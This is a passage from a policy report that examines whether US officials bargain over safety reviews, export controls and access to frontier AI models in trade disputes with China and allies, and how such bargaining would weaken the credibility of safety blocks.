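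China's decision concerned Qualcomm, an American maker of phone chips that had agreed in 2016 to buy the Dutch chipmaker NXP. Governments review mergers to stop companies from buying their way to a monopoly. Qualcomm needed approval from nine authorities, and all but China's had given it.

China never stated a demand, and its commerce ministry said that the review of Qualcomm's purchase of NXP had nothing to do with the trade dispute. But Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had resumed work on the review the day after Trump's first message about ZTE. American tariffs on $34 billion of Chinese goods took effect on 6 July. China had still not made a decision when Qualcomm's deadline passed on 25 July, so Qualcomm abandoned the $44 billion purchase and paid NXP a $2 billion break-up fee.

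The best evidence of a political motive came later, on 1 December. After Trump and Xi dined in Buenos Aires, the White House announced that Xi was open to approving the purchase if Qualcomm proposed it again. (Qualcomm said it was too late.) The presidents had been discussing tariffs, not the chip market. If the White House reported Xi accurately, China's competition concerns cannot have been what held up the approval.

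A similar sequence in 2025 probably made companies more suspicious. The United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China in May and lifted the restriction in early July. Less than two weeks later, China allowed Synopsys, one of the affected American suppliers, to buy the engineering-software company Ansys. A company that needs Chinese approval during a trade dispute now has good reason to expect politics to affect the decision, although no Chinese official has ever said that it does.

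### Chips and the affiliates rule

The controls on selling advanced chips to China are meant to keep them out of Chinese weapons programmes and supercomputers. In April 2025 the Commerce Department extended the controls to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed this in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the reversal was part of a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August the administration asked Nvidia and AMD for a 15% share of revenue in exchange for the licences, so it had used them to bargain with both China and the American sellers.

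Nvidia told investors late that month that the government had not yet published a rule for collecting the money. Meanwhile, Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. When Trump approved the H200 in December, he raised the government's share to 25%. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports that on 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, stopped presuming it would refuse such licences and began to review them case by case. Tech Policy Press's *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft* calls this change "the transactional turn".

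The affiliates rule is a clearer case because both governments traded security measures directly. BIS keeps a list of foreign organisations that it considers a security threat, and exporters need a licence to supply them. A company on the list could get round this by buying through a subsidiary. To prevent this, BIS extended the restrictions at the end of September 2025 to any company at least half owned by listed organisations.

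China responded in October with sweeping controls on rare earths. In a truce in November, the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year and China suspended its new controls. The American rule had been in force for about six weeks, and any security risk that justified it in September was presumably still present when it was suspended.

When the year ended, both sides extended the arrangement. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. In its background statement, the bureau gave the dates but did not say whether the danger from subsidiaries had changed. On 9 November, China said it would extend its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations for two months, also until about 10 January. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export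 controls on 16 U.S. entities for two* (2026), the Chinese commerce ministry said the decision carried out what the two sides had agreed in their eighth round of trade talks.

Two weeks later, China also extended until 27 January its suspension of a near-ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (Wang, 2026). These metals go into chips and military equipment. *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026), in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, covered the American extension as news about the truce. For exporters, the trade talks are probably a better guide to whether the American rule will return in January than any assessment of the threat.

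### Bargaining over controls or enforcing them

Rhodium Group estimated in December 2026 how bargaining and enforcement would each affect America's lead over China in computing power. It measured the lead as the computing power installed in the United States divided by all the computing power Chinese firms can use, at home or abroad. In the bargaining scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American AI chips through large American cloud companies. In the enforcement scenario, the United States stops chip smuggling, polices remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

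| US lead in 2030 | China expands its chip production slowly | China expands it successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

On these figures, bargaining would shrink the American lead most if China struggles to make its own chips, from 17 times to 5. If China succeeds, the lead would shrink only from 5 times to 3. So a negotiator who expects China to catch up anyway will think the controls are worth trading away while China will still give something for them, and one who expects it to struggle will want to keep them. Two officials who care equally about security could therefore disagree about bargaining.

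Rhodium Group predicts a middle course because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its technology advisers keep gaining and losing influence. November's events support this prediction. About a week after extending the suspension of the affiliates rule, BIS (2026) issued a new rule to stop Chinese companies from evading the chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. According to Rhodium Group, it appeared days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, when a president who wanted only a deal might have held it back.

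Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* argued in October that competition with China would set hard limits on Trump's dealmaking. The November rule is consistent with that argument, but an official might also tighten a control before a summit to have something to give up. If the rule survives the next round of talks, that would support Rhodium's argument.

The new rule also affects friendly countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS cited the risk that the chips would be diverted to China. The exemption makes sense as security policy because American regulators can supervise an American company more easily than a Malaysian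 one, but it also helps American cloud companies win business from local competitors. No official has publicly offered to lift the requirement in return for a trade concession.

### A rule that ranked allies

The closest precedent for a list of countries trusted with frontier models is Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which was meant to keep advanced chips and models from adversaries and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy chips with almost no restriction, arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia could not buy advanced chips, and most of the world was in between, with a cap on each country's chip imports. Scowcroft's *Export Controls Beyond Security* puts the capped group at about 120 countries.

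The rule was also the first to restrict the export of model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted open-weight ones. It banned the export of covered weights to the embargoed countries. Outside the United States and its 18 favoured allies, only companies headquartered in one of those 19 countries could store the weights, and only in data centres that met strict security standards.

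Biden's officials did not openly demand trade concessions, but a country whose chip imports were capped could get more chips by reaching an understanding with Washington. The White House said such an understanding would align the country's export controls, technology security and clean-energy efforts with America's. Clean energy has much less to do with whether chips leak to China than export controls and security do, so even a carefully drafted security rule left some room for other American aims.

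To exceed the caps in other countries, companies from the favoured countries had to keep 75% of their AI computing power in the favoured countries. This requirement made the hardware easier to protect and kept most of the investment in rich countries. A government in the capped group could not easily tell which effect the US government cared about more.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. By then the European Commission had complained about the restrictions on some EU members, and seven Republican senators had warned that buyers would turn to cheap Chinese substitutes. Officials can thus damage trust by ranking friendly countries, even if they ask for nothing in return. Jenner & Block expected that a replacement might give the United States leverage in trade negotiations, which published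 tiers would have made harder to use.

### Reviews that stayed apart from trade disputes

Medicine inspections have a much better record. Regulators inspect drug factories to check that medicines are pure and contain the right dose. In a 1998 trade agreement, the United States and the European Union agreed in principle to accept each other's inspections so that they would not both have to visit the same factories. Supporters of the agreement wanted it to save companies money.

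The US Food and Drug Administration delayed implementing a trade agreement for almost two decades because it was not yet satisfied about safety. It refused to rely on European inspectors until it had assessed them country by country, and it recognised the first group only in November 2017.

The arrangement then survived a trade dispute. On 1 June 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on European steel and aluminium, and the EU retaliated the same month. Neither side made medicine inspections part of the dispute. The FDA went on assessing the remaining EU members and recognised the last of them in July 2019. The two sides extended the system to veterinary medicines in 2023.

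Both regulators would lose if either withdrew, because each would have to send inspectors back to factories the other had already checked. A president would also gain little from threatening to end the arrangement, because medicines would still be shipped, with more paperwork, and no single inspection is valuable enough to trade for a tariff cut.

Shortly before Trump's threat, FAA staff also seem to have judged a Canadian jet on its merits, even though the United States had already imposed tariffs on important Canadian goods. Transport Canada certified Bombardier's new Global 8000 on 5 November 2025, and the FAA followed in December. Khaleej Times noted that the jet was the fastest civilian plane since Concorde, so the decision was valuable to Bombardier. Weeks later, the president tried to use the agency's certificates in a trade dispute, and the head of the agency publicly supported him.

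### What distinguishes the cases

| Case | Unrelated demand or payment | Did a national leader step in? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian aircraft, 2026 | Approve Gulfstream's jets | Yes | Canada approved them |
| ZTE, 2018 | Reportedly, lower farm tariffs | Yes | The ban ended, with a new fine |
| Qualcomm and NXP, 2018 | None stated | Probably | The purchase failed |
| Chips for China, 2025 | Magnets, and 15% of revenue | Yes | Sales resumed |
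| Affiliates rule, 2025 | Suspend rare-earth controls | Yes | Both sides suspended their rules |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | None stated | Only to issue and withdraw it | It barely took effect |
| Medicine inspections, 2017–2019 | None | No | Recognition continued |

The clearest difference between reviews that were used in trade bargaining and those that were not is whether a national leader took a personal interest. Specialists at the FDA and FAA handled foreign products on their merits during trade disputes, but no agency in these cases publicly resisted a president who wanted to bargain. Leaders tend to get involved when a single decision is worth a lot to the other side, such as whether a $44 billion merger is approved or a large company survives, and not in factory inspections.

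Predeployment review looks more like the cases that ended in bargaining than like the FDA's assessments of European inspectors, which were numerous and technical and followed criteria that both sides knew. The government reviews only a few frontier models a year, each worth billions of dollars to its developer. The agencies involved answer to the president, and White House officials themselves asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

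These cases are less alarming for allies than they may first appear. They are good evidence that Trump will bargain away a real security measure, but much weaker evidence that he will invent one. In the ZTE, chip and affiliates rule cases, American officials relaxed a restriction on a rival in return for something, and no one has shown that any of these restrictions began as a pretext. The aircraft case is the only one in which an American president threatened a friendly country with a new restriction on stated safety grounds, and he never carried out the threat.

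ZTE's ban became a bargaining chip only after the Commerce Department had imposed it for other reasons. A restriction on a frontier model could likewise become a bargaining chip in talks with an ally. The risk would be greatest after engineers had solved the technical problem but before officials had lifted the restriction.

We cannot estimate from these cases how often this would happen. They are famous because something went wrong, while routine approvals rarely make the news. Suppose governments made 1,000 decisions of this kind during trade disputes and bargained over 10 of them, and newspapers covered all 10 but only 5 of the other 990. Bargaining would then appear in 10 of the 15 known cases, or two-thirds, although the true rate was 1%. Known cases can also understate the rate if private threats go unreported.

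The cases are also not independent of each other. The five that involved bargaining, or probably did, come from three disputes between the United States and another country, with China in 2018 and 2025 and with Canada in 2026. Trump was president during all three. Adding the disconnection of Iran's banks from SWIFT would bring in another president and a wider coalition, but that case is also famous. A proper estimate would need a list of every valuable approval pending during a trade dispute, including those that drew little attention, and a comparison of how each progressed as the talks went well or badly.

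The evidence better supports a narrower prediction, that the agencies reviewing a frontier model are unlikely to stop Trump if he decides to make it part of a trade negotiation. Only the aircraft case comes close to showing whether he would do this to an ally over a model whose sales benefit American companies.

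## Whether the United States has bargained over allies' access to models

No public evidence shows an American official asking an ally for a trade or military concession in return for access to a frontier model. The Trump administration has come close in two related areas. In August 2025 Trump threatened to restrict exports of chips and other technology to countries that kept their digital taxes and rules. In December 2025 a trade dispute led his officials to suspend an agreement with Britain that covered AI. When access to models became scarce in 2026, allies waited, complained and in some cases joined an American-led pact, but nobody has reported that they had to make a concession to get access.

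### Europe's wait for Mythos

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, most of them American, a preview of Mythos. The European Commission, the EU's executive, tried for weeks to get access too, but still had none by 11 May, after four or five meetings with the company, according to Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Meanwhile, OpenAI was sharing its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the Commission's AI Office and with European businesses and governments. If Washington had wanted to pressure Europe by withholding such tools, it would presumably have objected to OpenAI's sharing as well.

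Anthropic had chosen the first users itself, but when it wanted to add about 70 organisations in late April, White House officials told it they were opposed. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the model down for the government, whose users included the NSA.

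The first worry was reasonable, since a small group from a private online forum had gained access to Mythos without permission on the day Anthropic announced it. The second was about computing time, which the government wanted for itself. That motive was selfish and unrelated to safety, but it was not coercive, because no ally could have gained access by changing a policy.

Britain did better than the EU, as its AI Security Institute was among the few foreign bodies that could evaluate Mythos from the start. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that the institute had a proven record while the EU's AI Office was still "an unknown quantity". A difference in track record is an ordinary reason to treat two applicants differently. If Britain had gained access through a trade concession, its trade relations with the United States would probably also have been good,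 but Washington had suspended the technology deal with Britain only four months earlier.

### Project Glasswing goes abroad

On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order on model review, Anthropic announced that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. That would bring the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Five weeks earlier, the White House had objected to 70 new members. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it had spent several weeks working with the US government, existing partners and the security industry, and that each new member would have to meet its security requirements first.

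The list of countries is the most useful evidence in this episode. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list that the Financial Times got from a person familiar with the matter. It includes Japan, South Korea, India, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and much of western Europe. Trump had threatened Canada's aircraft industry four months earlier, and France was the loudest European critic of American plans for AI supply chains at the time. An administration that was rewarding cooperative governments would be unlikely to start with Canada and France.

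Organisations applying to Glasswing did have to meet Anthropic's security requirements, but good security makes theft or misuse of the model less likely. No source reports that Japan, South Korea, India or any of the others gave anything in return for their places.

The expansion reached hospitals, power companies and software makers in EU countries but not the EU's own institutions. On 1 July the Commission was still hoping to get Mythos through Glasswing. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported on 10 September that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received Mythos 5 about three months after the first selected partners. The delay matters because the tool finds security flaws, but no one has identified anything the EU did to end it.

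### Lutnick at the G7 summit

The June shutdown gave American officials an opportunity to bargain. Three days after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners, he attended the opening dinner of the G7 summit in Évian, France, with representatives of the governments whose companies had just lost access. Several of them talked with American officials, mainly Lutnick, about a plan to let "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models. *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, cites three diplomatic sources, one of whom said the partners could be countries or companies.

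Foreign customers had just been cut off, so any condition unrelated to security that evening would have been a threat. Lutnick was well placed to set one, since he handles both tariffs and export controls. But the diplomats mentioned no such condition. The White House said only that it was in communication with its allies and still working on the security concerns about Anthropic's model.

CEPA warned that such a scheme would let Washington grant or remove access at will, leaving allies to scramble for places on the list. That would have given Washington leverage, and the scheme could easily have worked that way. Instead, Lutnick lifted the controls for everyone on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic had made security commitments by then, but no concession from any ally had been announced. If Lutnick had been planning to demand concessions from the G7 in return for access, he gave up his strongest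 leverage by lifting the controls.

The Europeans argued about trust. On the day of the dinner, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to China Daily's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). She was answering the Commerce Department's stated reason for the restriction. That would have been an odd response if Lutnick had privately asked for something else, although officials sometimes respond only to the public argument.

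### The EU joins Pax Silica

Eight days after that dinner, with Fable 5 still unavailable, the EU joined Pax Silica, Helberg's initiative to build AI supply chains without China. Stratfor's *Brussels Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica Alliance* (2026) reports that Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined with it on 23 June. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Israel and Singapore were among the countries that signed Pax Silica's founding declaration with the United States on 12 December 2025, according to Hudson Institute. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed, and later India.

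There are several reasons to doubt that the EU signed to get the models back, despite the timing. Finland and Sweden had already signed up on their own, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact*, and the Commission wanted the bloc to join together so that governments would stop joining one by one. According to MLex's *EU splits on US-led initiative*, the benefit European governments were weighing was access to AI chips. Glasswing's list also suggests that access to the models did not depend on joining the pact. It included organisations in Germany and the Netherlands three weeks before their governments joined Pax Silica, and French ones even though the French government called the pact an attempt to colonise Europe.

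The EU's negotiator sought guarantees of access to American AI as part of the bargain but did not get them, according to Reiners, the CEPA writer who thinks the kill-switch fear is overblown. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) mentions supply chains, European business and "tech sovereignty", but not access to frontier models. The only documented request to include model access in the bargain therefore came from the European side, and Washington rejected it or did not answer.

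If the administration had wanted to bargain over allies' access, it would have asked for something in return at that point. There is no sign that it did, though it may have wanted to keep its leverage for later.

The EU had already accepted an uneven bargain with the United States over chips. Under their 2025 trade framework, the EU is to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, a figure repeated in Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. It also promised to align its security safeguards with American requirements. In return, Washington promised only to "endeavor to facilitate" chip exports once those safeguards were in place, as CEPA's *What the US-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means* notes.

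Unlike safeguards, a purchase target does not reduce the risk of chips leaking to China. It is the kind of commercial demand that critics expect the United States to attach to model access one day. But the EU accepted the target as part of a tariff settlement, because it feared losing exports to America if it refused. The framework shows that this administration will put AI in the same document as cars and steel, but not that anyone withheld AI to obtain the other terms.

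Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, welcomed the EU into Pax Silica and said that it built on this trade framework and on an agreement about critical minerals. In his statement, quoted in Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026), he presented the three as stages of one partnership and did not make any of them a condition of another.

By November, Washington wanted to turn Pax Silica into a broader economic security pact, which members were to endorse in San Francisco on the 15th. European governments objected to its vague definitions, its use of the term superintelligence and the risk to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The last objection matters most here. If a future version of the pact limited what members may regulate, and only members could get restricted models,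 a European country could lose access by passing a digital law, without anyone making a threat. Euronews did not report a link between the pact and models.

### "Not up for negotiation"

On 1 July, the day Fable 5 returned, an EU delegation was in the United States to arrange a regular dialogue on technology. The two sides expected it to cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

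Regnier's remark is good evidence that the Commission feared the Americans would demand changes to European law in return for Mythos, but weak evidence that they had done so. Officials seldom rule out something that nobody has raised, so the Americans may have asked. A simpler explanation is that Washington had by then been attacking European digital rules in tariff talks for more than a year, and a spokesperson announcing new talks with the same government would want to repeat the Commission's position.

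The United Arab Emirates made a similar complaint more gently. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, said in June that it was "too early to tell" how decisions like the Anthropic order would affect his country's aim of gaining strategic autonomy by working with trusted partners (Axios, *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026). He also argued that America's economic weight and security depended on its technology being used around the world. Speaking to Axios for *Trump puts allies on notice*, he asked for trusted partners to help design the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

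The United States has attached a commercial condition to chip exports, but nobody has reported a comparable condition for models. When the United Arab Emirates agreed with Trump in May 2025 to import large numbers of advanced American chips, the White House announced that the Emirates would also invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as their own. That condition was commercial, because investing in American data centres does nothing to keep chips in the Emirates out of Chinese hands. The deal was also an exchange by the baseline test, because the Emirates did not yet have the chips and would have been no worse off without it.

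The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that the American system separates allies, which help build the technology, from clients, which can buy it only through a transactional relationship. If that is right, Gulf states and other large buyers would face commercial conditions sooner than Japan or the Netherlands, whose companies make equipment the American industry depends on.

### The NATO summit in Ankara

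*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, drawing on Politico, said Trump went to the NATO summit of 7 and 8 July with unusual leverage because his government decided which allies could use the best AI. European members wanted access, and Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that the alliance had to adapt to AI quickly. The subject was barely on the official agenda.

American officials wanted NATO members to move faster towards spending 5% of GDP on defence, and were angry that some had refused to let the United States use their bases for strikes on Iran. They could also apply pressure through American forces in Europe. Axios' *Trump's Iran grudge hangs over NATO summit* (2026) reports that the United States had cut its army combat brigades there from four to three and cancelled a deployment of about 4,000 troops to Poland. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced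 a six-month review of American forces on the continent, and PBS's *What to know about NATO's summit in Turkey* adds that it would examine whether the United States had full access to bases and airspace.

Documents therefore support two parts of the test. Officials stated what they wanted, and a base for bombing Iran has nothing to do with the danger from an AI model. The third part fails because Washington tied its displeasure to troops, and no official is on record as mentioning Mythos in the same context. The Commerce Department had lifted its controls a week before the summit, although keeping them for another ten days would have given Trump more leverage.

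This fits Reiners's argument that a White House with better tools for pressing allies will use those before it uses access to AI models. But Trump was willing to make the defence of Europe depend on help with an unrelated war, so he evidently has no principle against linking unrelated matters, and he could start using access to models as they become more important to allied armies.

### The suspended deal with Britain

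The clearest case of AI in a trade dispute with an ally came before Mythos. During Trump's state visit in September 2025, the United States and Britain signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a memorandum on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. Its commitments included closer work between Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. The memorandum was to take effect alongside progress on a separate trade agreement the two countries had reached in May.

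In December, Washington suspended the technology deal. American officials were reportedly frustrated with Britain's position in the trade talks, including its tax on the revenues of large digital companies and its food standards, which keep out some American farm products.

All three parts of the test point towards coercion. The demands were identifiable, although the public learned of them from press reports and not an official letter. Food standards and a digital tax are unrelated to the risks of AI. The two governments had written into the memorandum that cooperation depended on progress in trade.

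Still, this was a mild case, because Britain had signed a conditional promise and had hardly begun to receive the benefits, so it lost something it expected rather than something it had. The suspension shows that American officials will withhold cooperation on AI, even on testing, to get a trade barrier lowered, but no one presented it as a safety measure, so it does not show them misusing a safety review.

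The dispute also seems to have had little effect on testing. The British institute was able to evaluate Mythos in the spring, and in July it published joint results with CAISI on the Chinese model Kimi K3. Either the specialists kept cooperating despite the dispute or they soon resumed.

### Tariffs, chips and Europe's digital rules

On 25 August 2025, Trump wrote on social media that countries must remove digital taxes, laws or regulations he considered discriminatory, or he would impose substantial new tariffs and restrict exports of "our Highly Protected Technology and Chips". This threat is the best evidence that he might one day use models in the same way, because he publicly made continued access to technology depend on a demand unrelated to the danger of any technology.

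Trump did not mention AI models, and at the time no American official had applied export controls to the use of one. The phrase is broad enough to include them now that the Commerce Department has applied such controls. He has not carried out the export part of his threat against the EU, which kept its main digital laws. These are the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and other harms on online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms can use their market power.

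The pressure continued, mostly through tariffs. In November 2025 Lutnick told EU ministers in Brussels that they should rebalance their digital rules if they wanted relief from American tariffs on steel and aluminium. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called this blackmail. In December the US trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several possible targets, including the French AI developer Mistral. Seven months after making the steel offer, Lutnick signed the order against Anthropic, but no one has reported that he used the two measures together.

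The role of the EU's AI Act in these talks is less clear. In April 2025 the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose a draft code of practice under the Act for developers of general-purpose models. In November the Commission proposed delaying some of the Act's other rules, and the EU has since amended the Act. American pressure may have helped, but many European companies also wanted a delay. The lobbying is documented, but the claim that Washington traded tariff relief for weaker enforcement of the Act is an inference, and no published text makes access to a model depend on such enforcement.

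American officials accuse the EU of the same offence. A White House memorandum of February 2025 on European and other digital rules had the words "overseas extortion" in its title. The charge is worth considering because the AI Act gives the Commission review powers of its own. The Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, restrict the model if it finds a serious risk, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026. Schaefer noted in May that the Commission could class certain models as systemic risks under the Act but had not yet done so. By September, according to Axios (2026), Virkkunen was also working on a European framework for predeployment testing and trusted-partner access.

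The same test applies to both sides. If the Commission had warned Anthropic that it would restrict Fable 5 unless European specialists could examine Mythos, that would have been a hard regulatory demand but related to risk, much like Washington's demand that Anthropic fix the jailbreak. If it had delayed an American model until Trump cut the tariff on steel, that would have been economic coercion. There is no report of either. ENISA did get access to Mythos 5 within about six weeks of the date the Commission's powers were due to begin, and an American suspicious of Brussels could find that timing as suspect as Europeans find the EU's joining Pax Silica during the shutdown.

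### Where a demand is on record

| Episode | Demand on the ally | Unrelated to the risk? | Did access depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU's wait for Mythos, 2026 | None reported | – | – |
| Glasswing expansion, June 2026 | Documented: each organisation must be secure | No | Yes |
| G7 talks, June 2026 | None reported | – | – |
| EU joining Pax Silica, June 2026 | Inferred: join to regain access | Mostly | No evidence |
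| EU–US technology dialogue, July 2026 | Inferred: change EU laws | Yes | No evidence |
| NATO summit, July 2026 | Documented: defence spending and bases | Yes | No, troops were the lever |
| Deal with Britain, December 2025 | Reported: lower trade barriers | Yes | Yes, for AI cooperation |
| Trump's threat, August 2025 | Documented: drop digital taxes and rules | Yes | Threatened, for chips and technology |

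Allies might have received demands and kept quiet about them, but this is less likely for the EU, because 27 governments would have to discuss their response and some of them, like France, would be glad to expose an American ultimatum. Diplomats told Reuters about a dinner conversation with Lutnick within a day, and an administration official told Bloomberg about the dispute over computing power. Their silence about any demand in exchange for access to Mythos is therefore fairly good evidence that Washington did not make one to the EU.

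It is much weaker evidence for a country that negotiates alone and has a less free press, such as the United Arab Emirates, or for one that depends on American troops, such as South Korea or Japan. A private remark to one minister might never become public. The British case is in between. The condition was in the memorandum when the two governments signed it, but the condition attracted little attention until Washington used it.

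## What bargaining does to the credibility of a safety decision

A government that reviews AI models in secret expects other people to act on its decisions without seeing its evidence. Banks, hospitals and foreign ministries have to infer how dangerous a model is from whether officials blocked it. Economists call an action that conveys information in this way a signal. If officials also block models to extract favours, each block becomes weaker evidence that a model is dangerous.

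### What a block or a clearance tells outsiders

Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 models, of which 1,000 are dangerous. (These numbers are invented.) They block 90% of the dangerous models (900) and, by mistake, 5% of the safe ones (450). For someone who knows only that officials blocked a model, the chance that it is dangerous is 900 ÷ 1,350, or about 67%. Of the 8,650 models that pass, 100 are dangerous, or about 1.2%.

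Now suppose officials also hold back 30% of the models that would have passed, so that they have something to offer in trade talks. This adds 2,595 models to the blocked list, only 30 of them dangerous. The chance that a blocked model is dangerous falls to 930 ÷ 3,945, or 0.24, even though the reviewers are as accurate as before.

Officials could instead release half of the blocked models in exchange for concessions. Another 675 models would then reach users, 450 of them dangerous, and the dangerous share of released models would rise from 1.2% to 5.9%.

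| What officials do | Models blocked | Dangerous share of blocked models | Models released | Dangerous share of released models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the tests | 1,350 | 67% | 8,650 | 1.2% |
| Hold back 30% of passing models | 3,945 | 24% | 6,055 | 1.2% |
| Release half of the blocked models for concessions | 675 | 67% | 9,325 | 5.9% |

Holding back safe models leads people to ignore warnings. Imagine a bank that hears a model has been blocked and has to decide whether to rush out security patches before attackers get a similar open-weight model. Rushing costs it $1 million, and ignoring a real danger costs it $3 million on average, so it should rush if the chance of danger is above one in three. The bank therefore rushes when 67% of blocked models are dangerous. If blocking safe models as well lowers that share to 24%, the bank does nothing, and it ignores a real danger in 930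 of the 3,945 blocked models.

Releasing blocked models does more direct harm, because it increases the number of dangerous models in use. Customers who trust the clearance will take too few precautions, and those who don't will have to pay for their own tests. The true figure could also be worse than 5.9%, since buyers would offer the most for the most capable models, which are often the most dangerous. Past trade disputes suggest that releasing blocked models is also the more likely kind of bargaining, since American officials mostly traded away existing restrictions.

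Suspicion of bargaining can greatly weaken a safety decision's credibility, even without proof. Suppose the bank thinks it equally likely that officials hold back 30% of passing models and that they never do so. When it sees a block, it should put the chance of danger at about 0.35, compared with 0.67 if it knew officials never bargained and 0.24 if it knew they did. The estimate is below the midpoint of those two figures because officials who bargain block more models, so any one block is more likely to come from them. Suspicion alone thus causes about three-quarters of the loss of confidence that certainty would cause. The lack of public evidence that Washington has bargained over allies' access to models is therefore not enough to protect its credibility.

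An ally would learn even more from an actual offer. If an American negotiator offers to lift a block on a model in return for a tariff cut, the ally can conclude either that the model was always safe enough to release or that officials will release a dangerous model in exchange for concessions. Either way, the ally has good reason to trust the next safety decision less.

Outsiders can't easily learn the true rates from experience, because governments review only a few frontier models a year and nobody finds out what harm a blocked model would have done. People therefore judge the reviewers by what officials disclose about their evidence and by how those officials have behaved before.

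### The evidence behind the June order

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House hearing that the Anthropic order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments also review companies' export licence applications, but an is-informed letter does not require their formal approval.

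Review by several departments makes a decision more believable, because an official with a trade motive would have to persuade colleagues who may not share it. The June letter came from Lutnick, who also handles tariffs.

Kessler would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that this was the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre.

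This answer would be more reassuring if people could read CAISI's findings. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, three days before the order, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out Trump's executive order. In a letter of 26 June 2026, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible.

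The pause did not cover everything, since CAISI and its British counterpart published their results on the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. But outsiders know CAISI's opinion of Fable 5 mainly through Anthropic, which reported that CAISI's testers thought even the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Kessler and Anthropic may both be right, because strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap.

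Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the government had justified the controls with verbal evidence and that nobody had reported an evaluation led by experts (*The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, 2026). The public did not know what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Londoño dislikes government approval of models in general, but pointed out that even the Food and Drug Administration has to tie its decisions to specific technical risks.

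The complaint about verbal evidence started with Anthropic, which wrote on the day of the order that it had received only verbal evidence. The company had an interest in making the government's case look weak, but officials could have answered the complaint with a short written finding. In S&P Global's account of the hearing, Kessler named the office responsible for assessments but gave no test result.

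Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, doubted that the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the path in the executive order. If BIS uses export controls this way, a block may mean only that a developer declined a voluntary review. Such a block would still be some evidence of risk, because officials have more reason to worry about a model they have not tested, but it would be much weaker evidence than a failed test.

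### The Pentagon dispute

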